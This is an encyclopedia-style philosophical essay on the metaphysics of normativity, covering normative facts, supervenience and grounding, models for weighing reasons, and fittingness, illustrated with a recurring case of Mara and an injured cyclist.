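# The metaphysics of normativity: what normative facts are and how they relate to descriptive facts

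## What is a normative fact?

Normative facts, if there are any, are facts about what someone ought to do, what is good or fitting, or what is a reason for what. Philosophers in metaethics, the study of what moral and other normative thought is about, disagree over whether such facts exist. Those who accept them disagree over how they relate to the facts that scientists and ordinary observers describe. The subject is wider than morality. In *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, Tristram McPherson (2016) observes that even when nothing moral is at stake, it can be better for someone to spend a free afternoon in pleasant conversation than counting blades of grass.

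Suppose Mara has promised to meet a friend at noon. On the way she finds an injured cyclist, with nobody else about, and if she stops to help she will break her promise. Most people would say she ought to stop. The case follows one in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), an extract from the British philosopher W. D. Ross's book *The Right and the Good*. Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend "for some trivial purpose" and could bring relief to the victims of an accident by breaking the engagement.

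### Descriptive and normative claims

One can say a lot about this case without calling anything good, required, fitting or a reason. It is ten to twelve. The cyclist is bleeding and in pain. Mara told her friend that she would come, and the friend is relying on it. These are descriptive facts. Other claims about the case are normative: that Mara ought to help, that the cyclist's pain is a reason to stop, that her promise is a reason to walk on (even if other facts outweigh it), and that gratitude would be fitting afterwards. Claims about evidence are also normative, such as the claim that if Mara hears a cry, she has a reason to believe that someone is hurt.

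The words in a claim don't reliably show whether it is normative or descriptive. "Mara thinks she ought to keep her word" contains an "ought", but it describes Mara's psychology. "People in Mara's town disapprove of breaking promises" is also descriptive, since it reports their attitudes. "It would be callous to walk on" contains neither "ought" nor "good", but nobody who accepts it can be neutral about walking on. Philosophers call words like "callous" and "courageous" thick because people use them to describe and evaluate at the same time.

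A descriptive fact is one that somebody could state without normative words. This definition also deliberately leaves open whether normative facts can be descriptive. A chemist can tell us what is in the glass without using the word "water", and perhaps a long enough sentence about pain, promises and bandages could report the same fact as "Mara ought to help". Much of the disagreement among philosophers in this area is about whether any sentence without normative words could do this.

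Normative claims also differ in whether they concern what someone ought to do or what is good. "Ought", in the sense that matters here, applies to the options of an agent. "Good" and "bad" apply more widely. If the cyclist had been lying alone on an empty road, that would have been bad, even though there was nobody who ought to have helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* counts both sorts of claim as normative because they raise similar philosophical questions, and raises the possibility that claims about duty guide action while claims about goodness guide attitudes.

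Ross held that an act can be right without being morally good, or the reverse. If Mara stops only because she hopes for a reward, she does the right thing, but her act is not morally good, since a morally good act needs a good motive. Suppose instead that the cyclist waves her on and looks unhurt while bleeding internally. Ross would say that the right act was still to stop, because that is what she would see to be her duty if she knew everything. But walking on might be morally good if she reasonably believed it was her duty and did it for that reason. Ross knew that many people would say the right act depends on the agent's evidence instead. He replied that a person who later learned the full facts would say that stopping had been the right act, and would add only that nobody should blame Mara for walking on.

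### Concepts and properties

A concept is a way of thinking of something, and a property is a feature that things have. People thought about water for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of H2O, and someone who knows that a glass contains water can still wonder whether it contains H2O. Yet being water and being H2O are the same property. So the fact that two concepts differ does not show that they refer to different properties.

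People can too easily infer that two features differ because the thoughts about them differ. Someone can see clearly that helping the cyclist would prevent the most suffering and still wonder whether Mara ought to help. This is evidence that the two thoughts differ, but by itself it leaves open whether the two features do. That is the usual reply to G. E. Moore's open question argument of 1903, which starts from questions like this one.

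Nearly everyone grants that there are normative concepts, since nearly everyone has normative thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, those concepts refer to. They also use the word "normative" in different senses, as Finlay (2019) points out in *Defining Normativity*. Some call a judgement normative because it is about a special kind of fact. Others call it normative because of its psychological role, such as expressing what the speaker favours, and can consistently deny that such facts exist.

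### Authoritative and formal normativity

Suppose Mara's appointment was for a game of chess. Once the game begins, she ought to castle early, and she ought not to move a knight diagonally. Both uses of "ought" are correct, but neither seems to have the claim on her that the cyclist's injury has. Normativity with a real claim on what we do is called authoritative, or "robust" by some writers. Normativity that consists only in an action's meeting or violating a standard is called formal. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, give an example with an even weaker claim than chess. Jacob writes rules for anyone who enters his treehouse, including a rule that visitors must speak in rhyme. A visitor who speaks in prose has done what he ought not to do by the rules of the treehouse, but it is hard to believe that he has done anything he really ought not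 to have done.

Most people feel this contrast at once, but it has proved very hard to explain. Philippa Foot showed that a rule can apply to us whether or not we care about it and still lack authority. Rules of etiquette are an example, since a person who is indifferent to etiquette can still be rude. The word "reason" doesn't explain the contrast any better than "ought" does, because lawyers speak of legal reasons and chess players speak of reasons to protect the queen. John Broome, whom Finlay quotes, admits that he can explain "normative" only as "to do with ought", where the "ought" must itself be normative.

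According to McPherson, the authoritative "ought" is the one suited to settle a question that people ask when standards conflict. Suppose you have decided that the moral thing to do is to stay and help, but that pocketing some money and leaving would better serve your own interests. You may still wonder what you ought to do. You cannot be asking what you morally or prudentially ought to do, because you think you already know both answers.

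Some philosophers think the contrast is exaggerated. Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that reasons of etiquette and reasons of morality differ only in weight, much as a cent and a dollar are both money but differ in value. On this view, Mara ought to do whatever all her reasons together favour, and authority is not a further ingredient. Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, argues that philosophers should take formal standards more seriously, given how much people rely on them in judging and sanctioning one another. Finlay suggests that the facts being judged may all be of one kind, and that the difference may lie in the person judging, who wants the relevant end or accepts the rule.

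Howard and Laskowski's proposal works well for etiquette but has more trouble with the treehouse, where the rule seems to have no weight for most visitors. They discuss a similar case, the mafia's code of Omertà, and hold that it gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it. That is plausible, but a visitor who never accepted Jacob's rules still breaks them when he speaks in prose. A rule can therefore apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it, and some version of the contrast survives. Nobody doubts that there are facts about the rules of chess, so the dispute over whether there are normative facts is about whether anyone really has such reasons, and what having them consists in.

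### Two senses of "fact"

"Fact" is also ambiguous. In a worldly sense, a fact is a state of affairs in which a thing has a property, such as a fire engine's being red. In another sense, a fact is a true proposition, which is what the logician Gottlob Frege meant by the German word *Tatsache*. William Vallicella distinguishes the two by their relation to truth. A proposition is true or false, while a worldly fact is neither and instead makes a true proposition true.

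Anyone who thinks that Mara ought to help can call it a fact, in the thin sense, that she ought to help. Philosophers with a minimalist view of truth hold that calling it true that she ought to help is just another way of saying that she ought to help, and that calling it a fact adds nothing either. Someone who calls it a fact in the worldly sense also claims that reality includes Mara's obligation, just as it includes the cyclist's bleeding.

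The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity sets out a simple argument for the worldly reading. We think that torture is wrong in the same way as we think that torture is widespread. The thought that torture is widespread is accurate only if the world is a certain way, and one would expect the same of the thought that torture is wrong. This gives the worldly reading some initial support but doesn't prove it, because sentences with the same grammar can have different functions. The main question is whether every truth needs a state of affairs to match it. A philosopher who thinks so and accepts normative truths must also accept normative facts in the worldly sense, not only the thin one.

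### Four ways to connect the normative and the descriptive

If Mara ought to help, that surely has something to do with the cyclist's injury. Philosophers have tried to specify this connection using one or more of four relations.

Identity is the closest relation that could hold between the normative and the descriptive. Being water and being H2O are one property, for which we have two concepts. Similarly, being what one ought to do might be the same property as producing the most happiness. Identity is symmetric, so if water is H2O, then H2O is water, and neither is more fundamental than the other.

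The essence of something is what it is to be that thing, as a real definition would state it. To be an acid, on a standard account, is to be a proton donor. Essence has a direction, since donating protons explains what it is to be an acid, but being an acid doesn't explain what it is to donate protons. Essence is also more selective than necessity. Every acid is necessarily such that two and two make four, but arithmetic is no part of what it is to be an acid. A philosopher looking for the essence of the normative might propose that for Mara to have a reason to stop is for stopping to serve one of her desires.

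Grounding is the relation in which one fact obtains non-causally because of, or in virtue of, others. For example, a ball is coloured because it is red. Being red does not cause the ball to be coloured in the way that a kick causes it to roll, and the two properties are different, since blue balls are coloured too. Grounding therefore appeals to people who deny that normative facts are identical to descriptive facts. They can say that Mara ought to help because the cyclist is hurt and she can do something about it, while denying that her obligation is the same fact as either of those.

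One kind of property supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* describes a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to every microphysical detail. The copy has a different painter, but it cannot differ from the original in the shapes and colours on the canvas, because those supervene on the microphysical detail. Suppose a second Mara's situation matched the first's in every descriptive respect, down to the friend's impatience and the depth of the cyclist's wounds. It seems impossible that Mara ought to stop while her double may walk on. Philosophers call such claims ethical supervenience theses, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* traces to R. M. Hare's work of 1952. The many versions differ in which properties they take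 as the base and how strong they take the impossibility to be.

To say that normative facts supervene on descriptive facts is only to say that the normative facts cannot differ unless the descriptive facts do. This does not explain why the pattern holds, or imply that the descriptive facts make the normative facts what they are. For example, two spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume, or the reverse, so each property supervenes on the other. But neither explains the other, since the radius fixes both and explanation cannot be circular. Jaegwon Kim, once a champion of supervenience, came to call it a "surface" relation that "reports a pattern of property variation", in a passage that appears in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*. The pattern suggests that something deeper explains it.

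The match between Mara and her double could have several explanations. If being what one ought to do is identical to some descriptive property, the pattern follows trivially, as it does with water and H2O. A suitable essence or ground might also explain it. Or it might come from a rule governing our use of the word "ought", so that anyone who judges two matching cases differently is misusing the word. These explanations partly conflict, but they all predict the match, so the match alone doesn't show which is right. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this is partly why philosophers who want to say that one thing determines another now tend to speak of grounding.

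### Five families of view

Naturalists think a complete descriptive account of the world would include every normative fact. Attitude-based theorists agree that there are normative facts and trace them to what someone, often the agent herself, wants, values or would endorse. They also count as naturalists when these attitudes are ordinary psychological states, but some rely on a notion of rationality they do not try to analyse.

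Non-naturalists hold that some normative properties are *sui generis*, or of their own kind, though writers explain this phrase differently. Ross, who was clearly a non-naturalist, thought the moral order was "just as much part of the fundamental nature of the universe" as the structure that geometry describes. Derek Parfit also denied that normative truths reduce to any others, but he did not regard them as parts of reality in that way, so his view is closer to the thin sense of "fact".

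Expressivists start by explaining normative judgements. They think that when Mara concludes that she ought to help, she is forming something like a plan or an attitude of approval, not representing a special part of the world. Error theorists reply that she is trying to represent a normative fact, but is mistaken because there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie argued this about morality in 1977, and Bart Streumer has since defended it for all normative judgements.

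| Family | Are there normative facts? | Are they descriptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalism | Yes | Yes |
| Attitude-based views | Yes, and they depend on someone's attitudes | Usually yes, as facts of psychology; not where the view keeps an unanalysed notion of rationality |
| Non-naturalism | Yes, although Parfit denies that they are parts of the world | No, they are of their own kind |
| Expressivism | Not in the worldly sense; many expressivists accept them in the thin sense | No, because a normative judgement does not describe |
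| Error theory | No | There are none to be descriptive, and error theorists commonly add that none could be |

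## What is it for the balance of reasons to support an action?

When Mara finds the injured cyclist, she has a reason to stop and a reason to walk on. Most people would say that she ought to stop because her reason to stop is much weightier. This explanation assumes that reasons have weights that can be compared or added up, and it is hard to say what those weights are or how they combine.

### The reason relation

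A reason, in the sense that matters here, counts in favour of something. We also use the word for causes. In *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, Jonas Olson gives the example that a violent change in climate was the reason why the dinosaurs became extinct. The change explains the extinction but doesn't count in favour of it.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats being a reason as a relation with four places. According to a review of his book *Being Realistic About Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he writes it as R(p, x, c, a), meaning that fact p is a reason for person x in circumstances c to do action a. In an example discussed in The New York Review of Books, the fact that a fast-moving car will injure a pedestrian unless the driver turns the wheel is a reason for the driver to turn it. In Mara's case, p is the fact that the cyclist is bleeding, a is stopping to help, and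 c includes her being close enough to help. Someone on another continent is not in those circumstances, so the bleeding is not a reason for them to stop walking.

A reason is often an ordinary descriptive fact. That someone has a headache can be a reason to offer him an aspirin, and as Olson remarks, there is nothing metaphysically puzzling about headaches or offering aspirins. Philosophers are puzzled by the relation between them. So in the cyclist's case, the normative fact is not the bleeding itself but the fact that it *is a reason* for Mara to stop.

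Scanlon and Parfit both doubt that anyone can define the relation of counting in favour. If a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, and someone asks how it counts in favour, the only answer seems to be that it provides a reason. Broome, in *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it*, thinks this circle comes from an accident of English. People use "a reason" both for the fact that provides something and for what it provides. Suppose Caroline needs a loan, and so has reason to visit the bank. The fact that she needs the loan is *a* reason, and it gives her *reason* (with no article) to go. We can then define a reason without circularity as a fact that explains why someone has reason to do something. This leaves "having reason" undefined, and Broome thinks that is all Scanlon and Parfit meant to call indefinable.

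### A simple model

The simplest account of weighing gives each reason a number. We add up the numbers for each available action. If one action has a higher total than every alternative, the agent ought to do it. If two tie for the highest total, she may do either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* discusses a case much like Mara's, in which you have promised to meet a friend at a café but then see a child in a burning building. It gives the rescue a weight of 100 and the promise a weight of 25, though it warns that precise numbers are controversial. Suppose the cyclist's injury also has a weight of 100 and Mara's promise a weight of 25. Her friend has travelled a long way to see her, which adds 10 in favour of walking on. The balance still favours stopping, by 100 to 35.

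Mara could also phone for an ambulance and then walk on. The cyclist would get help later, which might be worth 60, and keeping the promise brings the total to 95, so she still ought to stop, but only just. If the ambulance station were round the corner and the call were worth 70, she ought to phone and go. The numbers are invented, but the model gives a definite answer for any numbers, and it shows why comparing an action with only one alternative isn't enough.

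Comparing an action with several alternatives can also change how much its reasons weigh. In a case that the encyclopedia takes from Frances Kamm, you can save the child only by suffering severe burns. Most people think you may then stand by instead, so the reason to avoid the burns must weigh at least 100, as much as the reason to save the child. But if you could also keep your promise to meet your friend at the café, standing by would be wrong, because you could at least have kept the promise. A reason with a weight of 25 seems to have outweighed a reason with a weight of at least 100.

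The puzzle disappears if we treat avoiding the burns as a reason to do one thing rather than another. It is a strong reason to stand by rather than go into the fire, but no reason to stand by rather than go to the café, since you avoid the burns either way. Philosophers call such reasons contrastive. If there are any, either the reason relation must have a separate place for the alternative, or Scanlon's "circumstances" must include it.

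### When reasons do not add up

Even with only two options, adding up the weights of reasons can give the wrong total. Shooting Vic would cause him pain, and it would cause him severe pain. Each fact is a reason not to shoot him, but adding their weights would count some of the same pain twice.

In another counterexample, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. But rain cools the runner, so a hot and rainy afternoon may be better for running than one that is only hot or only rainy. If heat weighs 6 against running and rain weighs 5, the two together might weigh 4 rather than 11.

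A common reply is that heat and rain count against running only because they make it miserable, so the fundamental reason is how miserable the run would be. The weather determines how miserable it would be, and that misery has a single weight of 4. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2023) claims to answer the challenges that aggregation and context raise for weighing. He defends the principle that fundamental reasons add up if they do not overlap and the background conditions stay fixed. This principle handles Vic's case as well as the weather. But we can apply it only if we already know which reasons are fundamental, and that depends on whether a fact is a reason because of its connection to value, fittingness or desire.

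In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask whether reasons could be like the numerical rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They find the comparison strained, partly because reasons such as promises and harms differ in kind and so seem to be more than numbers that one can always add up.

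Background conditions matter because many facts affect what we ought to do without being reasons themselves. Jonathan Dancy distinguishes several ways they do this. Mara's promise to meet her friend is normally a reason to go, but it might be no reason at all if the friend had forced it out of her with threats. The threats would be what Dancy calls a disabler. They would stop the promise from counting as a reason to go, rather than being a reason to stay away that could outweigh it.

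An enabler does the reverse, making it possible for something else to be a reason. A beaver's welfare can give us reasons and a bacterium's cannot, perhaps because only the beaver is sentient. On this view, sentience allows the beaver's welfare to count as a reason to help it, but is not itself an additional reason.

Other background facts change the weight of an existing reason. Nobody else is around when Mara finds the cyclist, which makes the cyclist's need a stronger reason for Mara to stop. The absence of other people is an intensifier, which some writers call an amplifier. If the cyclist had crashed while showing off, her recklessness might make her need a somewhat weaker reason for Mara to stop, and would then be an attenuator.

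The view that context can change a reason's weight in these ways is called holism, and its opponents are called atomists. An atomist can try to build the context into the reason. She may say that the reason to go is the fact that Mara *freely* promised, rather than the bare promise, and that this fact has the same weight wherever it occurs. This reply works quite well for promises but has more trouble with personal relationships, which the encyclopedia describes as perhaps the most widely accepted argument for holism. Suppose a parent can save either her own daughter or two other children, and that each life has a weight of 100. On these numbers she must save the two, but most people think she may save her daughter. Holists explain this by saying that parenthood at least doubles the weight of the daughter's life for her parent. An atomist could say that "she is my daughter" is a separate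 reason with a weight of at least 100. But the holist's description is more natural, because the relationship seems to matter by making the daughter's welfare more important to her parent, not by adding a separate reason.

Dancy went on to argue that context matters so pervasively that no finite set of principles could capture it. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this follows. It is hard to see why it would, since if threats always disable promises, that is itself a general principle.

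### Ranking rules instead of adding numbers

John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) explains the weighing of reasons without assigning them numbers. Horty starts from default logic, which computer scientists developed for conclusions that we draw unless something interferes. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion, because a more specific rule about penguins has priority over the rule about birds.

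Horty treats reasons similarly. Suppose Mara accepts two default rules, "if you have promised to do something, do it" and "if someone nearby is badly hurt, help". Her situation triggers both, and the fact that triggers each rule is a reason for what that rule recommends. She cannot follow both. The rule about helping ranks higher, so it defeats the rule about promises, and she ought to stop and help. The theory doesn't need to specify how much higher it ranks. Some rules can also remove other rules from consideration, which is how the theory handles disablers such as threats. Further rules can determine the ranking itself, so priorities may vary with the circumstances.

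The ranking may leave two conflicting rules unordered. Horty describes two ways to understand such a case. On the first, Mara ought to do each action, although she cannot do both. On the second, she ought only to do one or the other.

Horty's theory can handle the case of heat and rain, since we can write a separate rule for days that are both hot and wet and rank it wherever we like. The same freedom is a weakness when reasons do seem to accumulate. Suppose Mara has made promises to ten friends instead of one. In the basic theory, if a rule about helping outranks the rule about promises, it still does when there are ten promises, unless we add a rule for ten promises. The extra weight comes from the reasons themselves on the additive model, but Horty's theory needs a new rule to supply it. The theory therefore represents our judgments about such cases better than it explains them.

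### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A single total for each action also means that more than one action is rarely permissible at a time. Right now you may keep reading, wash the dishes or go for a walk. On the simple model, all three are permissible only if their totals are exactly tied for highest. Such a tie would be very unlikely, and a slight change would break it. If two actions tie at 5 and one improves to 5.001, the other becomes wrong.

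Ruth Chang thinks two reasons or options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose you are choosing between a career in law and a career in philosophy, and neither seems better. If they were equal, an extra hundred dollars a year would make the philosophy career better. Yet most people who found the choice hard before the raise would find it just as hard afterwards. The careers are still comparable, since a brilliant career in one may be clearly better than a miserable career in the other, but the comparison is not precise enough for a hundred dollars to decide it.

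If an action is permissible whenever no alternative has weightier reasons, parity explains why we so often have a choice and why slightly improving one option seldom takes that choice away. On this account, the balance of reasons sometimes doesn't single out one action, even when we have considered every reason and weighed them all correctly.

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reject parity, partly because of how comparative words such as "better" work in English, and Miriam Schoenfield objects that it conflicts with standard decision theory. Even philosophers who accept parity may doubt that it explains every case in which we have a choice. In the fire case, it would be *better* to save the child and suffer the burns than to stand by, which is why we admire people who do it. Presumably, then, there is more reason to save the child, and the two options are not on a par. But standing by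 still seems permissible. Philosophers use the word "supererogatory" for good acts of this kind, which go beyond what duty demands.

### Two kinds of weight

Joshua Gert answers that a reason can be strong in two different ways. His *Requiring and justifying* (2003) argues that theories that give each reason a single strength lead to intransitive or counterintuitive claims about which reasons are roughly equal. For example, you may decline a painful operation that would save one stranger, and you may also decline it if it would save three. If this showed that the reasons on each side were roughly equal in both cases, avoiding the operation would be about as important as saving one person and about as important as saving three. Saving one would then seem about as important as saving three. But if you could save either the one or the three by pressing a button, you ought to save the three.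 Chang could reply that being on a par isn't transitive, so the case doesn't refute her. An advantage of Gert's proposal is that it also applies when one option is clearly better.

A reason's justifying weight is its power to make an action permissible, and its requiring weight is its power to make the alternatives impermissible. According to a review of Gert's 2004 book *Brute Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gert holds that no amount of justification for an action is enough by itself to require it. Gert was writing about rational action, but other philosophers apply the distinction to morality.

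Kidney donation shows how this works. Daniel Muñoz, in *What we owe to ourselves*, gives it as an example of a supererogatory sacrifice. Suppose Ines could give a kidney to a stranger who would otherwise die. For illustration, let the reasons have these weights:

| | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Donating the kidney | 10 | 3 |
| Keeping the kidney | 8 | 0 |

An action is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of each alternative. Ines may donate her kidney, because the justifying weight of donating (10) is greater than the requiring weight of keeping it (0). She may also keep it, because the justifying weight of keeping it (8) is greater than the requiring weight of donating (3). If each option had only one weight, 10 for donating and 8 for keeping, she would have to donate.

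The model also explains why Ines is sometimes required to help. Suppose a minute's call on her phone would save the stranger. Her reason for refusing to lend it might have a justifying weight of 1. The stranger's need still has a requiring weight of 3, so she must lend the phone.

Making a single scale more lenient would not give the same results. In *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, Tucker (2020) considers a rule that permits an action as long as the reasons against it are no more than twice as heavy as the reasons for it. Under this rule Ines may keep her kidney, since 10 is less than twice 8. But suppose a surgeon can save either ten patients or only eight of them, without any sacrifice of her own, and the weights are proportional to the number of lives saved. The rule would wrongly permit her to save only eight. It treats every kind of reason alike, so it misses that one of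 Ines's reasons, unlike the surgeon's, concerns a sacrifice of her own.

Tucker therefore uses two scales. One compares the action's justifying weight with the alternative's requiring weight to determine whether the action is permissible. The other compares the action's requiring weight with the alternative's justifying weight to determine whether the alternative is ruled out. This allows for moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. If both options had a justifying weight of 2 and a requiring weight of 5, for example, neither would be permissible. Tucker argues that a model of weighing should not rule out dilemmas in advance. If there are none, as many philosophers think, that is because no reasons have such weights.

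The two scales do not determine which permissible option is better. Muñoz holds that the better option is the one with more requiring weight, so donating the kidney is better than keeping it by 3 to 0. Others add a third value for how strongly a reason commends an action. On either proposal, "ought" is ambiguous. Ines ought to donate in the sense that donating is the best thing she may do, but not in the sense that refusing would be wrong. Similarly, you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday, though you owe her only a card.

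In *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, Selim Berker argues that the distinction between two kinds of weight for reasons is "not in good standing", because the usual pair of parallel definitions fails to establish it. Tucker thinks the distinction is inescapable, since everyone agrees that reasons make some acts permissible and others required, and each of these is a role that a reason can play. But this does not establish that there are two separate quantities, because, as Tucker allows, the two roles might always go together, as having three sides goes with having three angles. The case for separate quantities has to rest on examples such as Ines's, where no single number seems to give the right result, and those examples are fairly persuasive.

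### Does "ought" explain reasons, or do reasons explain "ought"?

So far it has been natural to speak as though Mara's reasons come first and settle what she ought to do. Many philosophers take this to reveal what "ought" is. They say the fact that Mara ought to stop just is the fact that her reasons to stop outweigh her reasons to do anything else. This explains an unfamiliar fact in terms of something familiar to anyone who has made a difficult decision.

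Broome objects that some oughts do not come from weighing. Perhaps we ought never to have contradictory beliefs, however much good it would do to have them. If so, the rule against contradiction settles the matter without any weighing. Similarly, if Mara ought to do whatever has the best results, she weighs the good and bad features of each result. The fact that stopping is best then explains why she ought to stop, and no reason has to outweigh another.

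A defender of the balancing view can reply that these are limiting cases of weighing. A rule that nothing can outweigh is a reason with overriding weight, and the good features of a result can be reasons to bring it about. Broome concedes that the second case can perhaps be redescribed this way, but a redescription doesn't show that the balance of reasons explains the ought. The defender also needs an account of weight. If a reason's weight is only its power to settle what we ought to do, then explaining "ought" in terms of weight is circular.

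Joseph Raz raises a different challenge. Suppose you promise your partner that you will spend a bonus only on what is best for your daughter and ignore your own love of coffee. Later you see an espresso machine that you would enjoy very much, and your daughter has everything she needs. Raz thinks your enjoyment keeps all its weight as a reason, but you must not act on it because of your promise. You might then be required to act against the balance of reasons. The defender's best answer is that the promise is itself a weighty reason to spend the money on your daughter, so the balance may never have favoured buying the machine.

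Broome prefers to define reasons in terms of "ought". He calls a reason *pro toto* if it explains by itself why a person ought to do something. More often a fact plays only a part in the explanation, but not every such fact is a reason. The fact that 2,000 is less than 2,500 may help to explain why Caroline is in debt, and so why she ought to visit the bank, but it is not a reason for her to go.

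Broome defines reasons by analogy with forces. In mechanics, we explain a body's acceleration by taking the vector sum of things that have a direction and a strength, then dividing by the body's mass. Whatever plays the role of these things in the explanation is a force. In what Broome calls a weighing explanation, some facts count for an action and others against it, and each has a weight. If the facts in favour have the greater combined weight, the agent ought to do it; otherwise, it is not the case that she ought to. Whatever plays the role of these facts is a *pro tanto* reason, which counts to some extent but may be outweighed.

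Mara's promise helps to explain why she ought to stop, even though it counts against stopping, just as an explanation of how a rope moves when two teams pull on it has to mention the losing team. Broome admits that the weights of reasons are vague and need not add together, and that he does not know whether anyone will ever give a satisfactory account of how they combine. If nobody can, his definition of a pro tanto reason may not apply to anything.

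Olson objects more generally that Broome seems to need two unexplained relations, explanation and "ought", whereas Scanlon needs only one, counting in favour. Either of Broome's relations might turn out to be metaphysically troublesome. Broome can answer that everyone needs the relation of explanation anyway, since we use it in non-normative claims, such as that a ball is coloured because it is red. His account then has one basic normative relation, as Scanlon's does.

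Broome can also agree that the cyclist's injury explains why Mara ought to stop. He points out that we define magnetism by reference to the way iron objects tend to move towards a magnet, but the magnet explains those movements. Similarly, we might have to define "reason" by reference to "ought", although particular reasons explain particular oughts. He disagrees with those who put reasons first about what it is to be a reason, but both sides can explain Mara's case in the same way.

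Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star (2008), in *Reasons: Explanations or Evidence*, analyse reasons in terms of evidence rather than explanation. On their view, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if it is evidence that she ought to do it. The cyclist's bleeding is strong evidence that Mara ought to stop, and her promise is weaker evidence that she ought to walk on. Because evidence comes in degrees, the view naturally accounts for the weight of reasons. It also explains why the weights of reasons can't always be added together. Two newspapers that copied the same report are not twice as much evidence as one, and the two facts about Vic's pain overlap in much the same way.

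The main difficulty is that some evidence that a person ought to act does not seem to be a reason to act. Suppose Mara has walked past without noticing the cyclist, and a trustworthy doctor rings to say that she ought to turn back. The call is excellent evidence that she ought to, but surely the injured woman in the ditch, not the call, counts in favour of turning back. Kearns and Star accept that such testimony is a reason, and people do talk this way. If someone asks Mara why she is turning back, "the doctor told me to" is a sensible answer. Kearns and Star also don't have to say that the call adds to the weight of the injury, since the two pieces of evidence overlap.

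The reply is weaker if the doctor has made a mistake and there is no cyclist. The call is still evidence that Mara ought to turn back, so on Kearns and Star's view she still has a reason to. Anyone who thinks, as Ross did, that what we ought to do depends on the facts and not on our evidence will probably say that she only seemed to have a reason. Kearns and Star can insist that misleading evidence gives real reasons which the full facts outweigh, but then a reason need not have anything to do with what is good or bad about the action. Their account also needs a prior understanding of "ought", since it explains reasons as evidence about what we ought to do. Like Broome, they leave "ought" as the normative notion that still needs explaining, whereas for Scanlon it is the relation of counting in favour.

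## What makes a fact a reason?

The fact that the cyclist is bleeding is a reason for Mara to stop, but the fact that she is wearing a yellow jersey isn't. This difference is easy to explain, since bleeding is dangerous and Mara can do something about it. What the bleeding has in common with every other reason, including promises, headaches and the evidence for a theory, is harder to explain. Some philosophers think we can say nothing more than that they are all reasons. Others explain reasons through another normative notion, such as value. Still others explain an agent's reasons through what she wants, what she would want if she thought more clearly, or what she must accept in order to act at all.

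### Taking reasons as basic

Scanlon and Parfit think that nothing further makes a fact a reason. They can say that the bleeding is a reason to stop because the cyclist might die. But the fact that she might die is itself a reason, and explanations like this have to end with a fact that simply counts in favour of an action.

Philosophers call this approach "reasons-first" because it uses reasons to explain everything else that is normative. *Reason-based Value or Value-based Reasons?* defends an account of value in this spirit, on which for something to be good is for other facts about it to give us reasons to want it. Suppose a hotel is good because it is quiet and close to the sea. Those facts are our reasons to want to stay there. The hotel's goodness is just the fact that it has features which give us such reasons, and is not a further reason itself. The account treats more specific kinds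 of value the same way. For example, an admirable person is someone we have sufficient reason to admire.

Suppose a demon threatens to hurt your family unless you admire him. He is cruel and petty, and nothing about him is admirable. His threat still looks like an excellent reason to admire him. If being admirable is a matter of there being sufficient reason for admiration, the demon has made himself admirable by threatening you, which is absurd.

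This is the wrong kind of reason problem. A defender of the account has to exclude the threat while still counting facts about someone's courage or generosity. She can't do this by saying that the threat has no bearing on whether the demon is admirable, because she is trying to explain what being admirable is.

She can't distinguish the two kinds of reason just by saying that the right kind is a fact about the person we admire and the wrong kind is a fact about the benefits of admiring him, because it is also a fact about the demon that he will hurt your family unless you admire him. Parfit's better reply is that the threat is not a reason to admire the demon at all. He says it is only a reason to *want* to admire him and to make yourself do so if you can. This fits how admiration works. You can admire a firefighter because she was brave, but you can't admire the demon because he threatened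 you, so you would have to take a pill or hypnotise yourself.

Critics may reply that if you could admire people at will, you would have a reason to admire the demon. But admiring at will would be an action, like raising your arm, so Parfit could treat the threat as a reason to do it. His reply is plausible, though it requires us to reject the ordinary thought that you have a very good reason to admire the demon.

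### Fitting attitudes

McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, treat fittingness as basic. They accept that something is good when it is fitting to value it, an idea that goes back to Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing, but they reject the popular further claim that an attitude is fitting when there is sufficient reason for it. Howard (2019), in *The Fundamentality of Fit*, describes fittingness as the relation between a response and an object that merits it. However strong a reason the demon's threat gives you to admire him, he doesn't merit admiration, so the problem doesn't arise.

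Richard Rowland replies in *Reasons or Fittingness First?* that explaining value is no harder if we start with reasons than if we start with fittingness. His reply has some merit, because someone who can tell when admiration is fitting can also tell which reasons for it are of the right kind, and the reverse seems true. The case for putting fittingness first therefore depends partly on whether fittingness can explain reasons.

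McHugh and Way explain reasons in terms of good reasoning. On their account, a reason for a response is a premise from which someone could reason well to that response, starting from fitting attitudes. If Mara believes that the cyclist is bleeding and that she can help, she can reason well from those beliefs to an intention to stop. She could not reason well to that intention from the colour of the jersey. In *What is Good Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way (2016) add that good reasoning takes us from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes, other things equal. The qualification "other things equal" is needed because Mara can also reason well from her promise to an intention to walk on, even though other facts make that the wrong thing to do.

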